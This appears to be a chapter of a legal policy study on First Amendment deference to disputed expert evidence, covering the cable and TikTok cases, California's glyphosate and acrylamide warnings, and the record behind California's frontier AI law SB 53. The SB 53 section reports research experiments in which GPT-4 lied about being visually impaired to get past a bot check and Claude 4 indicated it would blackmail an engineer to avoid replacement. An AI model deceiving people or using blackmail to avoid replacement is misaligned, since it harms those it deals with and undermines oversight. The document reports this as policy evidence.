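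In 2025 the Supreme Court held that even if China had never obtained American users' data through ByteDance, TikTok had given no basis for thinking it unreasonable to predict that China "might" do so. This was an easier test for the government than the one in the first *Turner* decision, in 1994, when Kennedy asked it to show that local broadcasting was in "genuine jeopardy".

A legislature worried about an unlikely but severe harm could use this reasoning, but the justices tried to limit it. They stressed the "inherent narrowness" of their decision and the difficulty of getting information about foreign threats. An ABA Journal article attributes the deference to national security. In the opinion, however, the justices first took the rule on predictions from the cable case, which did not involve security, and then added that the government's judgment deserved "substantial respect" on security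 and foreign policy. A state defending a consumer-safety law could rely on the first point but probably not the second.

The TikTok case also involved less disagreement than the cable case. The House passed the law by 352 votes to 65 and the Senate by 79 to 18, and the justices found no sign that any legislator had disputed the risk to users' data. The doubts about how likely the harm was came from the company rather than from divided experts. The decision is therefore better authority for acting on a harm that has not yet happened than for acting when specialists disagree about whether it can happen.

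Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result but wrote separately, was more openly uncertain. Quoting an older case, he wrote that forecasting a foreign government's conduct requires "large elements of prophecy". He had serious doubts about whether the law was content-neutral, and did not know whether it would work. But he found the problem real and the government's evidence, gathered over years, compelling. He also noted that officials had negotiated with TikTok for a long time before Congress acted. That history helps a government because it shows that officials tried a milder solution.

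### Whether states get the same deference

The justices did not say in either case whether a state legislature would receive the deference they gave Congress. State legislatures share Congress's practical advantages over a court, since they can hold hearings and consult any expert they like. In 1997 Kennedy also referred to the reasonable conclusions of "a legislative body", which could include a state's. But federal judges defer to Congress partly because it is an equal branch of the same government, which a state legislature is not. Some state legislatures also meet for only a few months and have little staff to study a technical subject.

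California relied on *Turner* to defend its ban on selling violent video games to minors in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). The state argued that its legislature could choose between competing psychological studies and predict that the games caused aggression. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because *Turner* involved intermediate scrutiny, while California's law restricted speech because of its content and therefore faced strict scrutiny. Under strict scrutiny the state bore the risk of uncertainty, so ambiguous proof was not enough. The justices did not suggest that California deserved less deference because it was a state.

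Even a scientific consensus may not be enough to justify a law that suppresses one point of view. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled against Colorado over its ban on conversion therapy for minors. SCOTUSblog reported that Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson's dissent emphasised the medical profession's broad consensus that the treatment does not work.

States have done better when judges applied intermediate scrutiny. A federal appeals court found 2–1 that a Florida law keeping young children off social media platforms with addictive features was probably constitutional, according to MediaPost's *Florida Can Enforce Social Media Restrictions*. The Ninth Circuit upheld California's requirement that minors' accounts be private by default, according to JURIST's *US federal court upholds California social media youth protection law*. In its November 2026 ruling on climate disclosure,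 the Ninth Circuit also credited studies that supported California's emissions reports.

Ohio also won in the Sixth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* (2026), but no majority of the three-judge panel decided whether the state's evidence was good enough. Ohio's law requires social media companies to get a parent's consent before they make a contract with a child under 16. Judge Eric Clay applied strict scrutiny and thought the law passed, while Judge Kevin Ritz thought it failed. Judge Alice Batchelder voted for Ohio because the industry group challenging the law had not shown what the law would do across all the sites it covered.

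Clay's opinion is still informative, because he relied heavily on a document that resembles a scientific assessment, the US Surgeon General's 2023 advisory on social media and young people's mental health. The Surgeon General, the federal government's leading spokesperson on public health, accepted that social media benefits some children but found "ample indicators" that it can also seriously harm them. Clay upheld the law while admitting that much of the evidence showed only correlation, though some experiments suggested that social media was a cause. His approach is hard to reconcile with the video-game case, and another court might well decline to follow it.

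A state also has to show that its law does not burden speech more than necessary, and deference may help it less on that point. In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that kept protesters away from abortion clinics because the state had not considered milder measures that had worked elsewhere. A state could lose for this reason even with excellent evidence of a danger.

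### Evidence gathered after a law passes

Under *Turner*, a government can defend a law with evidence from after it was passed. Both sides submitted new studies when the case went back to the lower court, and the 1997 majority used them along with what Congress had known in 1992. An agency usually cannot use later evidence to defend its decisions.

Courts applying the test decide whether the legislature's conclusion was reasonable, so new evidence should mainly confirm or undermine an inference that lawmakers had some basis for drawing. It would be odd to call a prediction reasonable only because of a study done later. In practice, judges do not always distinguish later evidence from evidence that existed when the law was passed. Ohio's governor signed the social media law in July 2023, and Clay cited a December 2023 study and a 2024 psychologists' report without treating them differently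 from older sources.

Later evidence can also count against a law. O'Connor relied on data from mid-1994 to argue that the cable rules were not restoring the stations Congress had worried about. A state that passes a law while evidence is thin gains time to collect support for it, but evidence against its prediction may also emerge in that time.

Courts have not settled what happens when a reasonable prediction becomes outdated. In 2010 the cable company Cablevision asked the Supreme Court to overrule both *Turner* decisions. It said it now faced competition from Verizon's fibre-optic television service and so no longer had the power over broadcasters that had worried Congress. The government's lawyers (Kagan, Schlick and colleagues) replied in *Cablevision Sys. Corp. v. FCC* that Verizon's service had been available in only three of the 79 communities involved when the FCC made its decision.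 They also argued that a law under intermediate scrutiny must be judged by its general effect, not its effect on one company. The Court declined to hear the case.

### Choosing the experts

Lawmakers who need only substantial evidence for one side can invite witnesses who will provide it. Pliska quotes a 1997 article in the *Columbia Law Review* that warned of evidence "cobbled together by proponents of the legislation". O'Connor had a similar concern about the testimony that cable companies would favour their own channels. Much of it came from representatives of broadcasters and a consumer group that were defending the law in court, and she thought judges should treat it with some scepticism.

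Critics made the same complaint about the Ohio decision. AEI's *Flawed Appellate Decision Upholding an Online Parental Consent Mandate Merits Reversal* called Clay's reading of the evidence "exceedingly deferential". It quoted the technology writer Mike Masnick, who thought Clay opened the opinion with cherry-picked horror stories and ignored research showing a more complicated picture. That criticism is a little unfair, because Clay mentioned the benefits of social media and the limits of correlational studies, though he gave neither much weight.

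The adversarial process provides some protection, because a company can submit the studies that lawmakers ignored, and a judge can ask whether a reasonable legislator who read them could have reached the same conclusion. This works less well when the judge defers so heavily that the opposing studies hardly matter. Lee writes in *Manipulating Legislative Facts* that the Supreme Court has no consistent principle for deciding when to accept a legislature's facts. Norton (2025) writes in *Suspicion, Deference, and the First Amendment* that courts in free-speech cases often have to choose between deferring to a government's claims of danger and distrusting them.

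An assessment by a balanced group of experts would weaken the objection, because the legislature did not choose the experts and the text already includes the opposing view. But the challenger could also cite it as an authoritative statement of the case against the law.

Benjamin (2000), in *Proactive Legislation and the First Amendment*, proposed a stricter rule, under which courts would presume that a law burdening speech is invalid if it rests on a harm that has not yet occurred. A government could overcome the presumption only if the court itself found that substantial, irreparable harm was likely. Benjamin trusted neither legislators nor judges to predict such harms, so he wanted both to be convinced before a government restricted speech.

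His rule would prevent some unnecessary laws, but it would also require judges to make forecasts they are poorly equipped to make. The Supreme Court has not adopted it, and its TikTok decision is inconsistent with it. The rule would make it especially hard to defend laws against severe but unlikely disasters. A state worried about losing control of AI could readily argue that the harm would be irreparable, but it could not cite the International AI Safety Report for a finding that the harm was likely.

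## Glyphosate warnings: a cancer assessment that other agencies disputed

In the cable television case, the government won even though experts disagreed, because the justices asked only whether Congress had reasonable evidence for its prediction. Disagreement hurt California's case much more when the state tried to make companies warn customers that the weedkiller glyphosate causes cancer. California relied on an international assessment that most other regulators disputed, and in 2023 the Ninth Circuit held that requiring the warning violated the First Amendment.

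### What the cancer agency concluded

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the World Health Organization's cancer agency, appoints groups of scientists to review published evidence on suspected causes of cancer. In March 2015, one such group of 17 experts from 11 countries classified glyphosate, the main active ingredient in Monsanto's Roundup, as "probably carcinogenic to humans" (IARC, 2015). They found "sufficient" evidence that it causes cancer in laboratory animals but only "limited" evidence that it does so in people.

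IARC published the full assessment in *Some Organophosphate Insecticides and Herbicides* (2017), whose title page says it represents the working group's "views and expert opinions". The 17 scientists therefore endorsed their conclusion, whereas the International AI Safety Report carries a disclaimer that its text does not necessarily represent any contributor's views.

IARC's categories describe how strong the evidence is that a substance can cause cancer, not how many people will get it. Toxicologists call the potential to cause harm "hazard" and the likelihood of harm "risk". Bleach is a hazard because it can injure someone who drinks it, but a closed bottle in a cupboard poses little risk. Aaron Blair, who chaired the working group, told NPR (republished by Alabama Public Radio, 2015) that IARC asks whether a substance could do damage "in some circumstance, at some level of exposure".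 It does not try to find out how common such exposures are. "Probably carcinogenic" therefore doesn't mean that someone who sprays Roundup will probably get cancer, though a customer could easily read it that way.

EPA reached the opposite conclusion, that glyphosate is "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans". So did regulators in the European Union, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea. Part of this conflict arose because the agencies were assessing different things. The Australian pesticide regulator, APVMA, points out that IARC identifies hazards "even when risks appear to be low", so its findings are not directly comparable with regulators' risk assessments. But EPA also denied that there was a cancer hazard. It complained that IARC had considered only some of the relevant studies, had included unsuitable ones on worms, fish and reptiles, and had not allowed public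 comment or outside peer review.

In June 2022 the Ninth Circuit set aside part of EPA's latest decision on glyphosate because it found that substantial evidence did not support the agency's conclusion about cancer. EPA kept the conclusion and promised to explain it better.

### How Proposition 65 created a duty to warn

California voters passed Proposition 65 in 1986. It requires the state to publish a list of chemicals "known to the state to cause cancer", and requires businesses with ten or more employees to warn people before exposing them to a listed chemical. State officials must list every substance that IARC identifies as a human or animal carcinogen.

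The state's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment therefore listed glyphosate in July 2017. The same office had twice studied glyphosate in drinking water and found it unlikely to be a cancer hazard. Monsanto challenged the listing in the state courts and lost.

EPA made its own decision about greenhouse gases in 2009, after reading the climate assessments. In California, voters had openly delegated the decision to IARC, and no state official had to ask whether glyphosate was dangerous at the levels people encounter.

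A business can avoid the warning by proving that its product poses "no significant risk", meaning at most one case of cancer per 100,000 people exposed for a lifetime. Proposition 65 therefore treats a hazard as a risk until the business proves otherwise. A business that fails to warn faces penalties of up to $2,500 a day for each violation. Both the state and private citizens can sue, and citizens who win collect a quarter of the penalty plus their lawyers' fees. Many companies would rather print a warning than pay experts to prove in court that it isn't needed.

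### "Purely factual and uncontroversial"

The National Association of Wheat Growers, Monsanto and other agricultural groups sued California's Attorney General in November 2017. Judge William Shubb blocked the warning for glyphosate, first temporarily and then permanently, and the state appealed. The Ninth Circuit upheld Shubb's order 2–1 in *NAWG v. Bonta* (2023), with Judge Consuelo Callahan writing for the majority.

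Courts normally apply intermediate scrutiny when a government compels commercial speech. California wanted the more lenient *Zauderer* test, which applies only to statements that are "purely factual and uncontroversial". The Supreme Court has never defined that phrase, so the judges inferred its meaning from earlier cases.

A statement has to be true to count as purely factual, but a true statement can still mislead. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit approved Berkeley's notice about cell-phone radiation after checking it sentence by sentence. Callahan instead considered the overall message a customer would take from the glyphosate warning, as the dissenting judge in the Berkeley case had wanted to do with that notice.

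Callahan held that the warning was controversial in two ways. The first concerns the speaker. In 2018 the Supreme Court had ruled that California could not make pregnancy centres opposed to abortion tell women how to obtain one from the state, and the Ninth Circuit later explained that the notice forced the centres to contradict their mission. The second concerns the evidence. Callahan wrote that "uncontroversial" does not mean "unanimous", but that IARC stood "essentially alone" on glyphosate.

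### Five versions of the warning

California kept rewriting the warning as the case went on.

| Version | Message | Judges' main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Standard warning | Glyphosate is "known to the State of California to cause cancer" | "Known" has a special legal meaning that customers would not recognise |
| First alternative | California law lists glyphosate as causing cancer | It made the same claim in different words |
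| Second alternative | Adds that IARC found a hazard and that EPA had "tentatively" found none | It implied that the evidence was balanced or favoured IARC |
| Third alternative | Gives IARC's reasons and EPA's contrary conclusion, but keeps the word "known" | It still told customers that California knows glyphosate causes cancer |
| 2022 regulation | IARC says "probably carcinogenic"; EPA says "not likely"; other authorities "have made similar determinations"; risk depends on exposure | It still suggested that glyphosate is unsafe |

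The last version of the warning is the most relevant to an assessment that records disagreement, because it told customers about the dispute. State officials had also dropped the word "known" and consulted EPA about the wording. Callahan accepted that each sentence might be true, but she thought the warning implied that the evidence was evenly balanced. She found the reference to "other authorities" too vague to convey how widely regulators rejected IARC's view. She also objected to the word "risk", because neither IARC nor any regulator had found that glyphosate poses a cancer risk at real-world levels of exposure.

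The claim about even balance is debatable. The text named one body, IARC, that considered glyphosate a probable carcinogen, and said that EPA and an unspecified number of others disagreed, so an attentive customer would have gathered that IARC was outnumbered. But the text appeared under a bold heading that normally included the word "WARNING", and people reasonably assume that a company prints a warning because there is some danger.

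Better wording might not have helped, because Callahan also wrote that rewording the warning could not change the fact that "a deep scientific debate still exists". On that reasoning, a state that honestly describes a dispute also supplies evidence that its message is controversial. At an earlier hearing Shubb had suggested wording with more context, but the Attorney General refused because it would "dilute" the warning. A notice that fully conveyed how most regulators saw glyphosate would indeed have given people little warning.

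To support her view that the *Zauderer* test did not apply, Callahan cited the Supreme Court's decision on violent video games. She read it to mean that states may not regulate commercial speech using "controverted" evidence. That decision is a weak precedent here because the justices applied strict scrutiny.

The majority did leave open whether a government may ever compel a statement that is accurate but controversial, if its reasons are strong enough.

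### Why it also failed intermediate scrutiny

Although the warning failed the *Zauderer* test, California could still win by showing that it directly advanced a substantial interest and was no more extensive than necessary. Callahan agreed that protecting health is a substantial interest, but held that a warning about a risk no regulator had confirmed did not directly advance it. California could also publicise its view on its own website or in advertisements instead of making companies publicise it.

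The majority applied this test in only one paragraph. Its point about websites and advertisements would count against almost any warning label, because a government could almost always use those instead.

Callahan did not ask whether California could reasonably have believed IARC, though a court applying *Turner*'s substantial-evidence test might have. This may be because nobody in California had made a judgment she could defer to. The voters of 1986 could not have considered a classification from 2015, and the officials who listed glyphosate had no choice. If the legislature had held hearings on glyphosate and found IARC's evidence more convincing, the state would have had a better claim to deference, though it might still have lost.

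### Judge Schroeder's dissent

Judge Mary Schroeder would have sent the 2022 warning back to Shubb, who had never ruled on it. She described the warning as five accurate sentences and thought the majority had rejected it because of the disagreement it disclosed.

She argued that a case about abortion is a poor guide to product safety. Every warning about a product conflicts with its maker's mission to sell more of it, so that conflict can't be what makes a warning controversial. Callahan replied in a footnote that the companies' disagreement counted because most authorities in the debate supported it. That limit is sensible, but it makes the companies' own objection nearly irrelevant, since whether a warning is controversial then depends on the science.

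Schroeder also pointed out that the majority relied on EPA's view of glyphosate a year after the same court had found that view inadequately supported. The majority thought this mattered little to a free-speech claim. The majority could fairly cite regulators in several other countries, but it should probably have given EPA less weight.

Schroeder's most important argument is that if scientific debate is enough to defeat a warning, a company has a reason to pay for studies that keep the debate going. She cited *Merchants of Doubt*, a history of how industries financed research to cast doubt on the dangers of tobacco and other products. The majority conceded that her concern might have some validity but saw no sign that anyone had manufactured this controversy. It gave later judges no method for telling a real controversy from a manufactured one.

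### Acrylamide

California was no more successful with its warning about acrylamide, although that warning had far more scientific support. Acrylamide forms when foods such as potatoes, grains and coffee are fried, roasted or baked. IARC, EPA and the US National Toxicology Program all consider it a probable or likely human carcinogen, mainly because it causes tumours in rats and mice.

The California Chamber of Commerce challenged the acrylamide warning for food in 2019. Its experts argued that people process acrylamide differently from rodents. One of them reviewed 62 studies of people's diets and found no reliable evidence of a higher cancer risk. The state's experts answered that such studies are poor at detecting cancers that take decades to develop, and that some had found links to ovarian, breast and endometrial cancer. The Food and Drug Administration considered the risk to people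 unclear.

State officials then allowed businesses to repeat just one agency's finding, such as IARC's view that acrylamide is "probably carcinogenic to humans". On 2 May 2025, in *California Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California permanently barred the state and private citizens from enforcing the duty to warn about acrylamide in food. The judge wrote that there "need not be complete consensus" before a state may require a warning, but found too little agreement about the risk from food. The three agencies had found a hazard, but customers would read the warning as a statement about their own risk.

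California had also argued that businesses need to warn only if their food exceeds the official risk level. The judge replied that private citizens can sue anyway. Private citizens and others had issued 686 notices of violation over acrylamide since the case began.

The judge acknowledged that the state's evidence had become stronger since a 2021 ruling, but decided the case without a trial. When experts on both sides have credible evidence, a court usually needs a trial to decide who is right. Here the Chamber did not have to show that its experts were right, because a serious dispute was enough to make the warning controversial. The judge noted in passing that food companies had helped fund one of those experts' articles on acrylamide, which lends some support to Schroeder's worry about incentives.

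The state appealed in June 2025, and the parties scheduled mediation for February 2026, according to the National Law Review.

In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that Monsanto is not liable under state law for failing to put a cancer warning on Roundup (CBS News, *Supreme Court sides with Monsanto in case over cancer risks*). The dispute was about whether federal law on pesticide labels overrides state claims (Johnson, 2026, *U.S. Supreme Court backs Monsanto in its fight against liability*). The decision therefore leaves the Ninth Circuit's First Amendment ruling in place.

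Companies have used similar free-speech arguments against other warnings. A federal judge temporarily blocked New Mexico's label for products made with PFAS, or "forever chemicals", according to Law360's *Judge Finds NM PFAS Label Likely Violates First Amendment*. An industry group is challenging the mental-health warnings that California will require on social media. Calvert (2026), in *The Right Not to Speak*, calls such warnings subjective and thinks they probably violate the First Amendment.

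### Which AI duties these cases affect

The glyphosate case would be a serious obstacle to a law that made AI companies warn users about loss of control. Suppose a state required this notice: "Some experts believe that AI systems like this one could escape human control. Others consider this implausible." That is a fair paraphrase of the International AI Safety Report, and it has the same structure as California's 2022 warning about glyphosate.

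The state would have a weaker case than California did in one respect, because IARC concluded that glyphosate is a probable carcinogen, while the AI report takes no side. The report also does not show that the worried experts are a small minority, which would make the state's case slightly stronger than California's on that point. But the acrylamide rulings suggest that a warning is controversial even when experts are fairly evenly split. The state could still publish the assessment on its own website or pay to advertise it.

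By contrast, a developer can disclose facts about its own work, such as which tests it ran on a model, what the results were and whether anyone stole the model's weights, without taking a position on whether AI threatens humanity. Most of California's disclosure duties for advanced AI are closer to this kind of reporting. A state can also defend them without proving any danger. In its case against xAI, California told the Ninth Circuit that its law on training data serves an important interest in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. A developer could still argue that a particular disclosure is misleading, for example if the state made it publish a test score under an alarming heading.

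A duty to publish an estimate of catastrophic risk is harder to classify. The company would write its own estimate and could call the risk negligible, so it would not have to repeat a message it rejects. But it would have to speak about a disputed subject, and the Ninth Circuit objected to that in November 2026 when it ruled on California's climate-risk reports. That ruling is a closer precedent than the glyphosate case, but it is preliminary. The trial court has yet to decide the merits, and either side may ask for a rehearing, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026).

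The glyphosate case has little bearing on laws about what developers do, such as requirements to test a model, protect its weights from theft or be able to shut it down, because these laws don't compel a company to convey the state's message. If a company showed that such a law still burdened its speech, for instance by delaying the release of a model, the state would probably have to meet the substantial-evidence test. Disagreement among experts would then be much less of a problem, because a prediction can meet that test even if it is controversial.

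## California's frontier AI law and the record behind it

California's voters had left decisions about chemicals such as glyphosate to IARC, so the state had no legislative judgment about glyphosate to defend. But for advanced AI, its legislators heard testimony, read expert reports and wrote findings before passing SB 53 in September 2025. Their record contains considerable disagreement about the gravest risks, much of it from the International AI Safety Report.

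### The veto of SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener had tried to pass a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and needed at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Developers would have had to adopt safety protocols before training such a model, keep the ability to shut it down, and hire outside auditors. They would have been barred from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If a model killed or injured people, its developer could have owed up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offence, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the later bill, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

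Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He accepted that there was a problem to solve and agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted any solution to be based on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He also complained that the bill's requirements did not depend on whether people would use a model in a high-risk setting. He thought that covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous.

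Newsom asked for much more evidence than rational-basis review requires, though no court had told him to. His objections also supported opposite changes, because thin evidence is a reason for a narrower law and dangerous small models are a reason for a broader one. SB 53 addressed only the objection about evidence. It uses the same computing threshold as SB 1047 and reserves most duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A company challenging SB 53's scope could therefore quote the governor who signed it, and the committee's staff put much of his veto message on SB 1047 in the legislative record.

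### How the working group treated disagreement

After the veto, Newsom asked three academics to advise him: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court. Their group, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, published a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) in March 2025 and the final version in June. The report lists both Yoshua Bengio and Arvind Narayanan among the reviewers of the draft, so the group heard from people with very different views of the most serious risks.

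The working group took most of its account of the science from the January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report. It noted approvingly that the edition recorded where experts disagreed as well as where they agreed, and took the disagreement as a sign of "fundamental uncertainty" about where AI was heading. That inference is reasonable, but experts can also disagree because one camp has misread the evidence, and the working group did not examine that possibility.

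It then sorted the risks by the state of the evidence. It described the harm from scams, sexual images made without consent, bias and privacy violations as well established, and the evidence for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks, loss of control and large effects on jobs as "unclear but growing". It said that experts who looked at the same evidence on the second group made very different predictions, with some thinking the harms were decades away and others that they could arrive within months.

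Bommasani and colleagues addressed probability in one sentence, "Experts disagree on the probability of these risks", and then said that California would need to act anyway. They recommended policies that would produce evidence: disclosure by companies, access for outside evaluators, protection for whistleblowers, and a system for reporting harmful incidents. They did not argue for or against any bill.

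Experts disagree partly because AI companies hold much of the relevant information. Disclosure gives the government an earlier warning if the worried experts are right, and gives everyone better grounds to relax if the sceptics are right. A state that defends a disclosure law on these grounds has to show that the public lacks information it has good reason to want, but doesn't have to prove that a catastrophe is likely.

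But this reasoning could apply to almost every industry, since outsiders nearly always know less than the company does. A judge might ask why it would not justify compelling any business to publish its internal research. The state would need to distinguish AI from other industries, which again raises the question of how serious the danger is.

The working group also argued that evidence for policy should include simulations, modelling and historical comparisons as well as harms that have already happened. It gave the example that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict the damage. The comparison makes AI forecasting look more reliable than it is, because there is no theory of how future AI systems will behave that is as well tested as the physics of nuclear explosions.

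The historical cases are more persuasive. Tobacco companies confirmed in private that smoking was harmful while paying for public statements that stressed uncertainty. Energy companies produced accurate climate projections from the 1960s to the 1980s and similarly stressed uncertainty in public. The working group said it was not accusing AI companies of similar motives, but concluded that governments should demand disclosure early and have someone independent check it. A sceptic could fairly object that the group chose industries whose dangers turned out to be real and included no technology whose predicted disaster never came.

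AI companies supplied more evidence of biological risks between the draft and the final version. OpenAI reported in April 2025 that its models were on the cusp of being able to help novices create known biological threats. In May, Anthropic added safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out the need for them. The working group cited both developments, which came after the International AI Safety Report's evidence ended in December 2024. The California record therefore does not depend on that report alone for biological risks.

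### What legislators read

The same Assembly committee wrote two analyses of SB 53. The July analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), begins with the benefits of the most powerful models and their "serious catastrophic risks". It then gives critics' argument that the evidence is too limited to justify regulation, and answers it with the International AI Safety Report's passage on the evidence dilemma. The committee's staff cited the report repeatedly and described it as the work of nearly 100 experts from 30 countries, but did not mention its disclaimer that the text does not represent any individual contributor's views.

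They divided the risks much as the working group had. They wrote that deepfakes, bias and privacy violations had already done harm, while loss of control and widespread harm by malicious actors were "more speculative". That description is fair but awkward for the state's lawyers. An opponent would certainly quote it alongside *Turner*, which requires the government to show that the harm it fears is "real, not merely conjectural".

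In September the staff wrote that the risk from rogue or deceptive AI was "the subject of considerable disagreement among experts", partly because the body of evidence was small, though growing. They described several experiments. In one, GPT-4 tried to hire a person online to solve a puzzle designed to keep bots out, and claimed to be visually impaired when the person asked if it was a bot. In another, researchers gave Claude 4 information suggesting that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair, and the model indicated that it intended to blackmail the engineer. The staff acknowledged that these incidents all happened in research settings.

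They were less careful in places. They wrote that concern about loss of control was one reason several hundred experts signed a well-known statement on extinction risk. The interim International AI Safety Report had pointed out a year earlier that the statement does not explicitly mention loss of control.

The staff also described a classroom exercise at MIT in which students without specialist training used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. The working group had told policymakers to focus on marginal risk, the danger AI adds to what people could already do with tools such as search engines. The staff gave no results for students who had only a search engine, so the exercise provides little evidence about marginal risk.

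Opponents found useful material in the record too. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups said they shared the aim of safe AI but objected to the revenue threshold. They quoted the working group's warning that thresholds based on a company's characteristics seemed "generally undesirable", since small companies such as China's DeepSeek can build influential and risky models. Under intermediate scrutiny, opponents could argue that if the danger comes from the model, the law fits its purpose poorly because it burdens some developers of dangerous models much more than others. California's best answer is that large companies can afford the paperwork and that legislators may deal with one part of a problem at a time.

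Legislators amended the bill heavily on 5 September, and the committee's staff warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. The Assembly passed it a week later by 59 votes to 7, and the Senate agreed the next day by 29 to 8, according to Plural Policy, which tracks legislation.

### From "unclear but growing" to "there is concern"

The most important sentence in the findings says there is "concern" that advanced AI systems, unless their developers take reasonable precautions, could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks, including "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control". The list comes almost word for word from the working group, which had drawn on the International AI Safety Report.

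The working group called the evidence "unclear but growing". In his statement in the July analysis, Wiener wrote that the working group had emphasised the "growing evidence" of severe harm, but he left out "unclear". The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) finds only that the concern exists, and that finding makes no claim about the evidence.

Nobody can seriously dispute that finding, but it gives a judge little to defer to. In 1992 Congress found a "substantial likelihood" that cable companies would drop more local stations, a prediction the Supreme Court could call reasonable or unreasonable. California's legislators made no comparable prediction about AI. The closest they came was a heavily hedged finding that the working group's report and testimony at hearings reflected advances that "could pose potential catastrophic risk".

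The findings about information are firmer. Legislators found that leading developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all report consistently or in enough detail, and concluded that mandatory, standardised reporting is necessary. They also found that prompt incident reports would help the government respond to new dangers. A court could uphold SB 53 on these findings without deciding which experts are right about loss of control.

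Under the constitutional test, companies' voluntary disclosures help the state argue that the law's burden is light, but make it harder to argue that the law is needed. Anthropic supported the bill and told legislators that it would formalise what Anthropic and many competitors already did. Wiener likewise described SB 53, in a press release from the California State Senate, as putting companies' existing commitments into law. A company that opposed the law could answer that the state has no need to compel disclosures the industry already makes. Anthropic's reply, a plausible prediction, was that without the law competition would tempt companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes.

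### What the law covers and requires

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced models will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
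- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

Legislators narrowed the cyberattack provision late in the process. The July version covered a model that could "conduct or assist in" an attack, but the final version applies only if no person meaningfully oversees what the model does. It would probably exclude the largely automated intrusion that a developer reported in November 2025, because people stepped in at critical decisions. The best evidence of harm in the 2026 International AI Safety Report therefore mostly concerns attacks outside the law's definition.

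A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it tests for catastrophic risks, reduces them and protects its model weights from theft. It must follow that framework and review it every year. When it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. Every developer above the computing threshold must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must report it to an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law also protects employees who report dangers. Only the Attorney General can seek penalties under the disclosure rules, up to $1 million per violation.

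The state sets no standard for how safe a model must be and does not require approval before release. Legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. These concessions make the burden on speech easier to defend. They also weaken the claim that the law will directly and materially reduce the danger, because the working group had stressed that, in the case of tobacco, disclosure without independent checking was not enough.

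Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that publicly called loss of control implausible could cite the International AI Safety Report, which attributes that view to some experts. The recorded disagreement would then help protect the company from liability instead of helping the state defend the law.

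New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. The version that the legislature sent to Governor Kathy Hochul in 2025 gave developers 72 hours to report an incident and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It lacked SB 53's separate report for each new model and its yearly review of definitions. These provisions describe the bill before Hochul signed it, and current law may differ.

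Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Governor of California, 2025) presented the law as a response to the working group's "empirical, science-based analysis". Li, Cuéllar and Chayes said more modestly that the law "moves us towards" the principles in their report.

### Federal action and lawsuits

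In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to form a task force to confront state AI laws that were "more than minimally burdensome", and told the Commerce Department to list such laws, according to The News International's *States press ahead with AI laws despite Trump's warning* (2026). California had the most at stake because it had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). State legislators still introduced more AI bills by June 2026 than in the previous year.

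A president can tell federal lawyers to sue a state but cannot repeal its laws. EPIC, a privacy group that has contested each federal attempt to override state AI laws since the order, argues that federal agencies cannot repeal them either, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Congress can override state laws, and in June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". The bill would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported one safety group's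 complaint that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In late October there was still no comprehensive federal AI law, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*.

If Congress passed a ban like this, it would override SB 53 wherever the two conflicted, however good SB 53's legislative record. But the First Amendment also applies to Congress, so a company could challenge the federal duty to disclose catastrophic risks on the same grounds. Judges would then face the same disputed science, except that *Turner* plainly entitles Congress to deference.

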